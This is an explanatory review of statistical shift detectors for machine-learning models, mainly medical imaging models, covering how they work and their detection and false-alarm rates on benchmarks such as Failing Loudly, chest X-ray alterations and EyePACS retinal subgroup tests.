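# How sensitive shift detectors are, and how often they raise false alarms, on benchmarks and in real deployments

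## What a shift detector tests and how its errors are counted

A machine-learning model learns from past data, and its reported accuracy is measured on more data of the same kind. Once the model is in use, the data can change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a clinic starts to see younger patients, or a sensor ages. A shift detector compares recent data with reference data and raises an alarm when the two differ. It needs only the inputs or the model's predictions on them, not the correct answers.

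Comparing a model's predictions with the correct answers, called labels, is a better check than shift detection when the labels arrive promptly, but often they don't. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that labels in clinics frequently come late, cost too much or never come at all. Nobody can score a prediction of readmission within 90 days until the 90 days are over, and labeling an X-ray takes up a radiologist's time. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes the same point about any model that predicts future events. In medicine, a doctor who acts on a model's warning may also prevent the event, and then, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes, nobody can know what would have happened without the warning.

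*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated how delayed labels affect a monitor that raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls more than 5% from its baseline. With instant labels, the alarm came soon after the decline began, but with labels a month late, it never came. This was almost inevitable because the month's delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, though a month of unnoticed decline is still a serious problem. Label-free tests on the most predictive inputs also missed the decline, with p-values well above 0.05 throughout. Monitoring without labels is faster than waiting for outcomes, but some failures don't show up in the inputs.

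### What can change

Let X stand for the input, such as an X-ray or a set of laboratory values, and Y for the correct answer. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between input and answer, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model that was trained on elderly patients and is now used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic. Real cases can be harder to classify. Dolin and colleagues count a new assay for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, as a covariate shift because its results are not comparable with the old ones, but P(Y|X) has also changed if the same reading now corresponds to a different degree of damage.

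In a prevalence shift, which many papers call label shift, the answers change in frequency while each kind of case looks the way it always did: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Winter brings a hospital more influenza patients, with the same symptoms as the few it saw in June. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivated the assumption by the direction of cause in medicine, where diseases produce symptoms. (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, print the condition with P(Y|X) fixed instead. That looks like a slip, because their own method resamples the reference cases to new class proportions, which only makes sense if P(X|Y) is fixed.)

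A subgroup shift changes the mix of groups already present in the reference data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) describes an eye-screening model validated on patients from many hospitals but then used mainly in hospitals with poorer imaging, or in a district where most patients belong to one ethnic group. Every new image resembles some image in the reference data, so software that checks images one by one for outliers flags nothing, even though the collection as a whole is unusual. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) explains that an outlier casts doubt on one prediction, whereas drift may call for retraining or withdrawing the model.

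P(Y|X) can also change while the inputs do not, for instance when a new clinical guideline assigns a different diagnosis to the same findings. No detector that uses only inputs and predictions can detect this. Medical authors often reserve the term "concept drift" for this case, while the literature on data streams uses it more loosely for change over time in either the data or the relation to be learned.

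### One test, step by step

Suppose a hospital's model assigns each chest X-ray a probability of pneumonia. Staff first choose a reference window, say 2,000 X-rays from a period when they had checked the model and found its performance acceptable. The detector compares these with a test window, the latest 500 X-rays. Statistical tests lose sensitivity as the number of variables grows, so instead of comparing the images pixel by pixel, the detector reduces each one to a few numbers, in this case only the pneumonia probability. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) built its widely used pipeline around this reduction.

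The remaining steps are classical statistics. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) summarizes them. The detector computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be small when the two windows come from the same distribution. It then computes the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least this large if nothing has changed. If the p-value falls below the significance level, usually 5%, the detector raises an alarm. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that nothing changed, because the window may have held too few cases to tell.

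**The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test** compares the two windows on one variable at a time. For every cut-off, it calculates the share of cases below that cut-off in each window, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of the reference X-rays score below 0.2 and only 48% of the recent ones do, the statistic is at least 0.12. With windows of 2,000 and 500 cases, a gap of about 0.07 triggers an alarm at the 5% level.

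**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares many variables at once. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in average value, between the two distributions, that any function from a chosen class of smooth functions can produce. In practice the computation runs on a kernel k, a measure of similarity between two cases:

MMD² = average k within the reference window + average k within the test window − 2 × average k between the windows

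If the windows are alike, a case is as similar to cases in the other window as to those in its own, and the sum is near zero. To get a p-value, the detector usually pools all cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes MMD, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as that of the original windows. The computing time grows with the square of the number of cases.

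**The classifier two-sample test** trains a classifier to tell reference cases (labeled 0) from current cases (labeled 1). It trains on part of the mixture and measures accuracy on the rest. If the two windows are the same size and there is no shift, accuracy stays near 50%. On 500 held-out cases, 269 correct answers (just under 54%) are enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. The classifier needs no disease labels, but it needs training cases from the current period, and each new test window requires a new classifier. Roschewitz and colleagues left the method out of their comparison for that reason.

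**Output-based detectors**, also known as black-box shift detection, apply such tests to the model's own predictions, as in the pneumonia example. The idea comes from Lipton and colleagues and suits prevalence shifts because the share of patients the model flags depends on prevalence. If a fraction π of patients have the disease, the model flags a share π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) of them. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a rise in prevalence from 10% to 20% lifts the flagged share from 17% to 24%. The method can work even if the model is quite inaccurate. It fails only if sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly one, because the model then flags sick and healthy patients equally often.

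**Feature-based detectors** use an encoder network to summarize each input as a set of numbers, then compare these summaries, typically with MMD. They can pick up changes that have little to do with the diagnosis. For example, two scanners may produce visibly different images but lead to almost the same pneumonia probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues found that feature-based detectors were generally better at detecting such changes, while output-based detectors were better at detecting prevalence shifts. Both kinds of detector can miss a shift because they reduce many different inputs to the same few numbers.

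**The Bonferroni correction** limits false alarms when one decision rests on several tests. A model that grades eye disease on a five-point scale outputs five probabilities per image, so an output-based detector runs five KS tests. If the tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. Bonferroni divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 1% here, and the detector raises an alarm if any p-value falls below that. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another, but makes the detector somewhat less sensitive.

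### Counting errors

The detection rate (called power in statistics and sensitivity in medicine) is the share of real shifts of a given kind and size that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of tests on unchanged distributions that raise an alarm. The significance level is the false-alarm rate a test is designed to have, but the actual rate can differ and has to be measured.

Koch and colleagues describe the usual way to measure a detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Researchers draw a reference window and a shifted test window from a large dataset, run the detector, and repeat. The detection rate is the proportion of repetitions that raise an alarm. To measure the false-alarm rate, they draw both windows from the reference distribution instead. Roschewitz and colleagues used 200 repetitions, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5% a margin of error of about three percentage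 points either way. That margin does not include variation between hospitals, because the repetitions all draw on the same collection of patients.

"False positive" can mean an alarm when there is no shift or an alarm on a shift that does the model no harm. Koch and colleagues name the possibility of harmless shifts as an important limitation of their approach. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* counts an alarm on a harmless shift as a false positive, although in the statistical sense it is a correct detection. A hospital may find such alarms just as tiresome as those raised when nothing has shifted, but a stricter significance level won't eliminate them, because a test with a large enough window will detect any real difference.

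Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a shift and the first alarm. It depends on the detection rate. If each weekly window after the shift has a 40% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the first alarm takes an average of 2.5 windows (1/0.4). *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) describes the aim of a monitoring chart as making the delay as short as possible while keeping false alarms below a set rate. Continuous monitors such as CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of evidence for a change, express this limit as an average run length, the expected number of observations or tests before a false alarm.

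### How much data a shift needs

Suppose a detector compares the share of women in two windows of n patients each, and half the patients in the reference window are women. Even without a shift, the difference between the two shares varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(0.5/n). That is 7 percentage points with 100 patients per window and half as much, 3.5 points, with 400.

For a detection rate of 80% at the 5% level, the true difference δ has to be about 2.8 standard deviations: 1.96 to reach the alarm threshold, and another 0.84 so that four windows in five get past it. Setting δ = 2.8 × √(0.5/n) and solving for n gives

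n ≈ 3.9 / δ²

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% women then takes about 390 patients per window. Detecting a rise to 55% takes about 1,570, and a rise to 52.5% about 6,270. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Even an unlimited reference window would at most halve the number needed in the test window, because the test window's own noise remains.

The square-root rule also applies beyond proportions. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula for the power of the classifier test, the classifier's true margin over chance is multiplied by the square root of the number of held-out cases. By that formula, a classifier that is right 55% of the time needs about 620 held-out cases for an 80% detection rate, and one that is right 52.5% of the time needs about 2,470. For MMD, Gretton and colleagues prove that the smallest detectable distance between two distributions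 shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

They also warn that no test can guarantee a detection rate at a fixed sample size without some assumption about the shift. For example, one can draw m² cases from any distribution and define a second distribution that picks each of those cases with equal probability. The two distributions differ, but more than 60% of the time a sample of m cases from the second contains no repeats and looks exactly like a sample from the first. A detection rate therefore means little unless its author states the shift and its size.

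### From a published figure to a monitor in use

Researchers choose the size of the shift in a benchmark, and they tend to choose large ones. Koch and colleagues simulated one subgroup shift by filling the test window entirely with images from patients who had other eye diseases, a group that made up about 10% of the full dataset. If that group grew from 10% to 19% at a clinic, the change would be a tenth as large, and by the inverse-square rule a detector would need roughly a hundred times as many images to achieve the same detection rate.

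A less visible assumption is that cases are independent of one another. The framework of Dolin and colleagues assumes this within each window, and Rabanser and colleagues left data with strong correlation between neighbouring time steps to future work. Hospital data often come in groups of related cases. Roschewitz and colleagues used a mammography dataset with four images per exam, and they sampled and shuffled whole exams to avoid inflating the false-alarm rate. In the extreme case where the four images gave identical measurements, 1,000 images would carry only as much information as 250, the true noise would be twice what the test assumes, and a nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm about 33% of the time.

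Published false-alarm rates also usually describe a single test. A monitor that runs a 5% test every week will average 2.6 false alarms a year even if the data distribution never changes, and a Bonferroni correction over a model's outputs does not account for the repeated weekly tests. Some industrial measures, such as the population stability index with its customary threshold of 0.2, do not set their thresholds from a chosen false-alarm rate.

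What counts as a shift also depends on the reference window. Researchers can draw the reference window and the unshifted test window at random from one dataset, so they know that nothing has changed between them. A hospital has no such pair. If it compares its patients with the manufacturer's validation data, as Koch and colleagues propose for medical devices, the detector may raise an alarm on the first day because the hospital differs from the validation sites. Using last month's patients avoids that problem, but a slow decline can then go undetected because each month looks much like the one before. A reference window from July will cause the detector to flag every influenza season as a shift.

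## Artificial image shifts: the 2019 benchmark and a 2026 successor

*Failing Loudly*, which Rabanser and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, is a common reference point for shift detectors. They altered some of the test images from two standard collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, in known ways and counted how often each detector raised an alarm. MNIST contains 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of object. Both collections are simple by today's standards, but researchers still copy the experiment's design.

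### Ten kinds of alteration

Noise came at three strengths, with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, where a change of 1 is invisible. Geometric changes, which combined rotation, sideways movement and zoom, also came at three strengths. An adversarial shift nudged every pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Class removal, which Rabanser and colleagues call "knock-out", deleted images of one class, producing an artificial prevalence shift. The last two kinds combined a geometric change with a change in the mix of classes.

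Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images (for class removal, of the images in that class). The test samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. The tests used a 5% significance level, and the team repeated them on five random splits of the data. The best detector overall was an output-based one that ran a KS test on each of the classifier's ten output probabilities and applied a Bonferroni correction. Its detection rates were as follows.

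| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all shifts | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large shifts | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Medium shifts | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Small shifts | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| 10% of images altered | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 100% of images altered | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| Class removal | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Weakest noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

Each rate for a single kind of shift, such as those in the last two rows, comes from 30 runs (two collections, three shares of altered images and five splits). The 10% rate for the weakest noise is therefore three alarms in 30 runs. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise three or more alarms in 30 runs about 19% of the time with no shift at all, so there is little evidence that this detector found the weakest noise, even with 10,000 images.

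The class-removal row mixes easy cases with nearly impossible ones. If a class makes up 10% of the data, removing a tenth of its images lowers its share only to about 9.1%. By the usual sample-size formula for comparing two proportions, detecting that change 80% of the time takes roughly 16,000 images per window, even before the Bonferroni correction. A detection rate of 70% at 10,000 images is about what one would expect if the detector caught nearly all of the two larger removals and almost none of the smallest.

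The averages also depend on the choice of shifts. Leaving out the two weaker kinds of noise would raise the 79% average at 10,000 images to about 94%. Nobody knows how often a deployed model meets each kind of shift, so neither average predicts how well a monitor will work in deployment.

Using only the predicted class, instead of the ten class probabilities, cut the detection rate at 1,000 images from 70% to 46%. The classifier two-sample test had a detection rate of 21% at 100 images and 67% at 10,000. MMD worked best on summaries from an untrained encoder network, with a detection rate of 61% at 1,000 images. The team did not run it on larger samples because of the computation required.

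*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with three of the weaker detectors and came within three to five percentage points of the published rates on average. The pooled figures average over large differences between image collections. With 1,000 images, all three detectors caught every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10.

### The alarm on MNIST's official split

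Rabanser and colleagues also compared the official training and test sets of MNIST, which most users treat as a random split, and the detectors raised an alarm. Many of the most unusual images were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centered. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (5% divided by the 784 pixels of an image).

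The alarm was correct as a check on whether the split is random, because the split was never random. The creators' web page, *The MNIST Database*, states that the two sets have no writers in common. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced each digit to its source and found that half of the 10,000 test digits come from high-school students and the other half from only 48 employees of the US Census Bureau. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) counts 539 writers in the training set, none of whom wrote any test digits. The sixes in the two sets can be expected to differ because different people wrote them.

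The answer is less clear for a monitor in use. Next month's patients are always different people from last month's, so an alarm is useful only if they differ by more than two groups of people normally would. The KS test can't show this, because it assumes that every digit is independent, while each of the 48 employees wrote about 100 test digits, including about ten sixes. By a rough calculation, a correlation of about 0.2 between sixes by the same writer would raise the variance to about 2.2 times what the test assumes, which would be enough to lift the p-value to the threshold. A correlation of that size seems plausible for handwriting. The data are certainly not a random split, but the p-value greatly overstates the evidence that the two populations of writers differ.

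Rabanser and colleagues used a rough method to judge the shift harmless. They labeled the images that looked most typical of the new data and measured the classifier's accuracy on those. They also used this method to judge a shift harmless in COIL-100, a set of object photographs, where the reference images showed one side of each object and the test images showed the other. The detectors raised an alarm, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

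### Thirty altered versions of chest X-rays

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on medical images in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They used two public neural networks that recognize findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and altered X-rays from a collection that neither network had trained on. They applied ten kinds of alteration, including changes to brightness, blur, rotation, lower resolution and a blocked-out center, each at three strengths. The weakest were slight, such as a three-degree rotation. Every image in the test window received the same alteration.

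The detector was MMD, with 200 images per window and 999 random relabellings. It ran separately on the network's internal representation (the 1,024 numbers computed just before the final layer, compressed to 64) and on five of the network's outputs. Two networks and 30 conditions gave 60 comparisons. MMD raised an alarm in 58 of them (97%) using the representation and in 31 (52%) using the outputs. At the weakest shift strength, the alarm rates were 90% and 45%.

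Each comparison used a single pair of windows, so the 97% is the share of conditions that set off the detector, not the chance that any one condition would set it off in a fresh window.

A detector that used the model's outputs came first in the 2019 benchmark but a distant second in the 2026 one. The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the reversal. The 2026 X-ray conditions included no prevalence shifts, the kind of shift that suits output-based detectors. The 2026 experiment also compared outputs with a representation from a trained medical network, whereas *Failing Loudly* compared them with cruder summaries of the pixels. Finally, at least 90% of the variance in the five X-ray outputs lay along a single direction, so together they provided little more information than a single number would. Badea and colleagues caution that this last point does not explain the gap by itself.

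Both networks also missed the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the team had set in advance, reaching 0.73 and 0.71. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the finding higher than a random patient without it. The team kept the networks and disclosed the decision. In a follow-up with two other networks that met the minimum, the representation triggered an alarm on 28 and 29 of the 30 conditions, and the outputs triggered one on 20 and 16. Weak networks are therefore probably not the reason for the gap between the representation and the outputs.

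### A change that never reaches the outputs

The study includes a control that separates whether a shift is detected from whether it does harm. A network's final layer computes each output as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. If an output were a + b, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 would leave it unchanged. The representation has 1,024 numbers, and only 11 of the 18 outputs turned out to be active, so the representation can move in 1,013 independent directions without changing any output. Badea and colleagues moved the representations along one such direction, at three strengths in each of the two networks.

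The representation-based detector raised an alarm in all six cases, and the output-based detector in none. The outputs changed by less than one part in a trillion. The alarms were correct, because the representations had moved, but they did not show whether the predictions had become worse. The resulting MMD values lay within the range that the altered X-rays produced, so the moves were not extreme.

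To compare this artificial case with alterations to real images, Badea and colleagues split the change caused by each of the 30 alterations into a part that can affect the five outputs and a part that can't. At the median condition, about 87% of the change (in squared length) could not affect the outputs, compared with 99.5% for a change in a random direction. The share that can affect the outputs is therefore small, but much larger than chance would suggest.

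The representation-based detector also misses some shifts, because it keeps only 64 numbers out of 1,024. When the team moved the representations in a direction outside those 64, the detector raised no alarm in six attempts. In the follow-up networks, deliberate changes to the outputs reversed the first result. The output-based detector caught all four of the larger changes, while the representation-based detector missed all six.

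Badea and colleagues then tested which signals predict harm, which they measured mainly with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the true answer (1 or 0). The average change in the predicted probabilities forecast the worsening of the Brier score with a typical error of 0.007, about half the error from guessing the average harm seen in other conditions. The representation-based signals did no better than that guess. But when the team measured harm as a loss of AUC, MMD on the representation forecast it best. That part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that one should decide which kind of deterioration matters before choosing a signal to watch.

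### How little 30 clean windows can show

To measure false alarms, Badea and colleagues ran each detector on 30 pairs of unaltered windows per network. Both detectors raised one alarm in 30 for one network and two in 30 for the other. These results are consistent with the nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but also with much higher rates. For two alarms in 30 pairs, the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.8% to 22%. A detector with a 15% false-alarm rate would raise two or fewer alarms in 30 pairs about 15% of the time.

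For larger samples the margin of error follows a simple formula, which Yadav and Bottou use for classification errors. If the rate is ν and the number of windows is n, the 95% margin is about

2 × √(ν(1 − ν)/n)

Estimating a 5% false alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 windows, which a hospital that tests once a week would need 35 years to collect. A sample of 60 windows is too small to confirm a 5% rate, but it can expose a detector that raises far too many false alarms. Pullu and colleagues ran 60 comparisons without a shift and found that one of their detectors, which used a fixed threshold instead of a p-value, raised false alarms in 50% to 100% of them.

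Researchers can generate 1,800 windows in an afternoon by drawing them repeatedly from one dataset, but measuring the false-alarm rate on such windows mostly checks that the code works. When both windows are random draws from the same pool, a test that gets its p-value from random relabelling is mathematically guaranteed to have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. In the first check by Badea and colleagues, all the windows came from the same 2,000 images, so each image appeared about six times on average.

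They also ran a more demanding check, taking reference windows from one part of the collection and test windows from another part with different patients. Across both networks, the two detectors raised seven alarms in 120 windows (5.8%). That is reassuring for this collection, though the windows again overlapped and so held less information than 120 separate ones. Monitoring in real use is harder still, because the windows come from different weeks, with different staff, equipment and patients.

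### Corruption suites and resampled subpopulations

Many other benchmarks use the same method as *Failing Loudly* on a larger scale. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and glass blur, to standard test images at five strengths each. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) reports results on the resulting 75 test sets. Researchers mainly use these benchmarks to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses, but those who develop detectors use similar corruptions. *Conformal C2ST* (2025), for example, evaluates a new variant of the classifier two-sample test on CIFAR-10 images with adjustable amounts of blur, swirl or noise.

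The adjustable strength of this design lets researchers plot the detection rate against the size of the shift and find the point where a detector stops working, which natural data rarely allow. However, *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which deals with adapting models rather than detecting shifts, uses only the highest of the five strengths. Detection rates measured only at that strength would be a poor guide to how well a detector catches a scanner drifting slowly out of adjustment.

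A second design leaves the images unaltered and changes how often each kind appears. The simplest version removes a class, and Koch and colleagues built their retinal subgroup tests in the same way. MetaShift is a large collection of photographs for this purpose, with annotations that describe how any two of its subsets differ. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, applied a range of artificial shifts to real tabular datasets. They note that most detectors address only one type of shift, and they recommend running several complementary ones together, with significance levels tuned to the dataset.

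Resampling uses only real images, but that doesn't make the shift realistic, because the researcher still chooses which group grows and by how much. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts between real data sources, notes that collections built from real photographs can also have unrealistic shifts. According to *GSCLIP* (2022), artificial shifts are well defined but unrepresentative, while collections of real shifts tend to be small or to lack systematic annotation. A researcher who uses natural data often knows that two sets differ without knowing how.

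### Do the rankings hold for natural shifts?

CIFAR-10.1 shows that a shift nobody designed can be hard to detect and still cause many more errors. Its creators collected about 2,000 new photographs and tried to match the original CIFAR-10 as closely as they could. People see no difference between the two sets, yet classifiers make roughly twice as many errors on the new one. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) reports that an early attempt to tell the sets apart with a classifier two-sample test failed. It then detected the difference by training an MMD kernel on 1,000 images from each set and testing on about 1,000 more. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) also found a clear shift, using 1,500 of the new images. For comparison, the output-based detector in *Failing Loudly* detected the strongest noise more than half the time with only 50 images.

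Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tested several known detectors on this shift and two other natural ones (pathology slides from different hospitals and heart-disease records from different countries). They also tested their own method, Detectron, which trains extra classifiers to agree with the model on its training data and disagree with it on the new data. Detectron raises an alarm if disagreeing is unusually easy. The detection rates below are for 50 cases, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

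| Detector | New CIFAR-10 photographs | Pathology slides | Heart-disease records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based | 12% | 87% | 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 4% | 59% | 98% |
| MMD with trained kernel | 5% | 69% | 27% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble of models | 74% | 13% | 32% |
| Detectron (entropy version) | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The output-based detector, which performed best in 2019, averaged 47% with 50 images in *Failing Loudly*. Here it ranged from 12% to 87%, and at least one of the older methods beat it on each of the three shifts. The classifier two-sample test did very poorly on the photographs but was nearly perfect on the heart-disease records. Part of that difference may come from the underlying model, since on those records the test used decision trees while most of its rivals used a small neural network. Because the ranking of detectors varied so much across natural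 shifts, no ranking from artificial shifts can hold for all of them. Detectron came first on all three, but its inventors ran the comparison, and three datasets are a small sample of possible shifts.

Rankings also depend on the amount of data. The trained-kernel MMD that worked with about 1,000 photographs was useless with 50. Ginsberg and colleagues measured its detection rate at 24% with 10 photographs and 5% with 50, though a sound test should detect shifts more often with more data. A kernel trained on so few images may behave erratically.

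In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) found similar instability with aerial photographs. They ran widely used open-source detectors on windows of 16 to 64 images from collections other than the one used for training. Detection generally improved with larger windows, but the same detector behaved differently across models and target collections. They counted alarms only on shifted windows, so a detector that did well with 16 images may have been sensitive, or it may have raised alarms on almost any window, shifted or not.

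A direct test of whether detector rankings carry over from artificial to natural shifts would run the same detectors on both and compare the rankings. Pullu and colleagues come closest to this, but they changed the underlying data and kept the shift artificial. After reproducing the *Failing Loudly* results, they ran the same tests on 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They divided the rows into 50 consecutive blocks and introduced a change partway through by altering a label they had constructed.

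Three of the five detectors, two based on KS tests and one a standard MMD test, raised alarms on 98% to 100% of the blocks that the team had left unaltered. All three had matched the published image results. For the KS test on individual columns, Pullu and colleagues trace the problem to identification numbers in the table, one column of which has 5.9 million distinct values. The reference rows and the current rows came from different parts of the data, so these numbers differed with or without the artificial drift. They produced a KS gap of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the artificial drift.

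A faster approximation of MMD did much better, although the two had performed about equally on the images. It detected 80% of the affected blocks when the change was strong, and none when the change altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels. Unlike the standard version, it used all 2.75 million rows of each block instead of a sample of 3,000, and had its alarm threshold set from blocks without drift. Much of the difference may therefore come from sampling and calibration, which a ranking of detectors by name doesn't account for.

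The detector's false-alarm rate was about 3%, or one unaltered block in 29. That block was almost certainly the one in which Pullu and colleagues found a sharp spike in every scenario. Its product collections were 19% larger than those in the reference data, and its similarity scores were more than 10% lower. The detector had found a real difference, which counted as a false alarm only because the researchers had not introduced it.

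## Subgroup changes in 130,486 retinal images

Koch and colleagues simulated shifts by choosing which patients' images went into the test window. They used retinal photographs from a multi-hospital collection in California, held by the company EyePACS. Doctors use such photographs to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels from diabetes that can cause blindness. After the team removed images with inadequate quality or missing information, 130,486 images from 31,805 patients remained. Each had a disease grade from 0 (healthy) to 4, an image-quality rating and a record of the patient's sex, ethnicity and other eye diseases. The team could use these labels to fill a test window with images from women only, for example, while the detector received only the images.

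### Why checks on single images miss a subgroup shift

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem with an experiment on handwritten digits. It used ODIN, a common method that flags an image if a classifier is unusually unsure about it, and set the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary digits. ODIN flagged 80% of fives when the classifier had been trained without them. When the training digits included fives and the new data consisted only of fives, ODIN flagged 4%, because each five looked normal on its own.

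A change in the patient mix matters if the model works less well for some groups. In the 2024 study, the model's sensitivity for referable disease (grade 2 or higher) ranged from 0.50 in Native American patients to 0.79 in Indian patients. The 0.50 is based on 261 images, of which perhaps 40 showed referable disease, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. But sensitivity was also low, at 0.54, in white patients, who had nearly 3,000 test images. If a clinic's patients changed from mostly Indian to mostly white, the share of referable cases the model misses could rise from about 21% to 46%.

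Koch and colleagues trained this model for demonstration and say it is not fit for deployment. Commercial systems do much better. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight of them on 202,886 screening visits in London (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*). Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and sensitivity for the more severe forms was largely consistent across ethnic groups. But among patients with no visible retinopathy, the share that a system flagged differed between subgroups by as much as 44 percentage points. A change in the patient mix could therefore send many more healthy people to human graders, even if the system still detected the disease.

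### Three detectors and two kinds of sample

Koch and colleagues compared a classifier two-sample test, MMD with a kernel that a neural network learns from the data, and the output-based detector from *Failing Loudly*. All three used a 5% significance level.

The classifier test and the learned kernel both need training images from each side, plus separate test images. If the same images were used for both, a network could tell the two sides apart by memorizing them, even without a shift. The output-based detector needs only test images, because the grading model already exists.

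The numbers of images below are per side, so 500 training images means 500 from the reference data and another 500 from the current data. The classifier test did best overall, with these detection rates:

| Current images | Training images | Test images | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality too poor to grade | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| Lowest acceptable quality only | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Patients with other eye diseases only | 500 | 500 | 100% |
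| White patients only | 100 | 500 | 100% |
| Asian patients only, or African-descent patients only | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Latin American patients only | 2,000 | 500 | close to 100% |
| Women only | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

Only the images in the first row were unlike anything in the reference data, and all three detectors found them easily, though MMD needed about 200 test images. Latin American patients already made up 70% of the reference data, so a window of only Latin American patients differed from it less than a window of any other group did, and the two detectors other than MMD missed the shift. Koch and colleagues suggest that a shift towards a rare group is easier to detect because it resembles a shift to unfamiliar images. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the shift to white patients took fewer training images to detect than the shift to Asian patients, although white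 patients were twice as common.

The output-based detector did as well as the classifier test on patients with other eye diseases, and had a perfect detection rate even with only 100 test images. Koch and colleagues think the other diseases affected the model's grades. Prevalence probably contributed too. By a rough calculation from the published sensitivities, about 45% of these patients' images showed referable retinopathy, compared with 14% of all test images. The shift was therefore partly a prevalence shift, which output-based detectors are well suited to detect.

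The classifier test had been one of the weaker methods in *Failing Loudly*. Koch and colleagues suspect that it did well here because researchers have more experience training image classifiers than training kernels. Roschewitz and colleagues later got good results from MMD on medical images with other encoders. The classifier test also had an advantage in this comparison, because it used training images from the current period in addition to the 500 test images. Nobody tested the output-based detector with the same total, which for the shift in patient sex would have been 30,500 current images instead of 500.

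### The shift in patient sex

With 1,000 training images, the classifier test flagged the all-female window 4% to 8% of the time, regardless of the number of test images, which is no better than chance. MMD's detection rate reached 18% with 500 test images, which is little better in practice.

Doctors can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but neural networks can learn to. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93 after training a network on 173,819 images labeled by sex. A shift detector is trained only on labels for whether each image is reference or current. The current images all come from women, but so do 60% of the reference images. Even a network that identified sex perfectly would be right only 70% of the time, because it would correctly classify all the current images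 but only the 40% of reference images that come from men.

Under Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a detection rate of 79% on 500 test images per side corresponds to a network that is right about 54% of the time. The conversion is rough because Koch and colleagues compared average scores instead of counting correct answers, but it suggests that the network had learned only a small part of what it could have learned. More training images would help, and an earlier version of the study, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), supports this. Koch, Schürch and colleagues trained on all their images, about 78,000 reference images and 47,000 images from women, and detected the shift 78% of the time with 100 test images and every time with 500.

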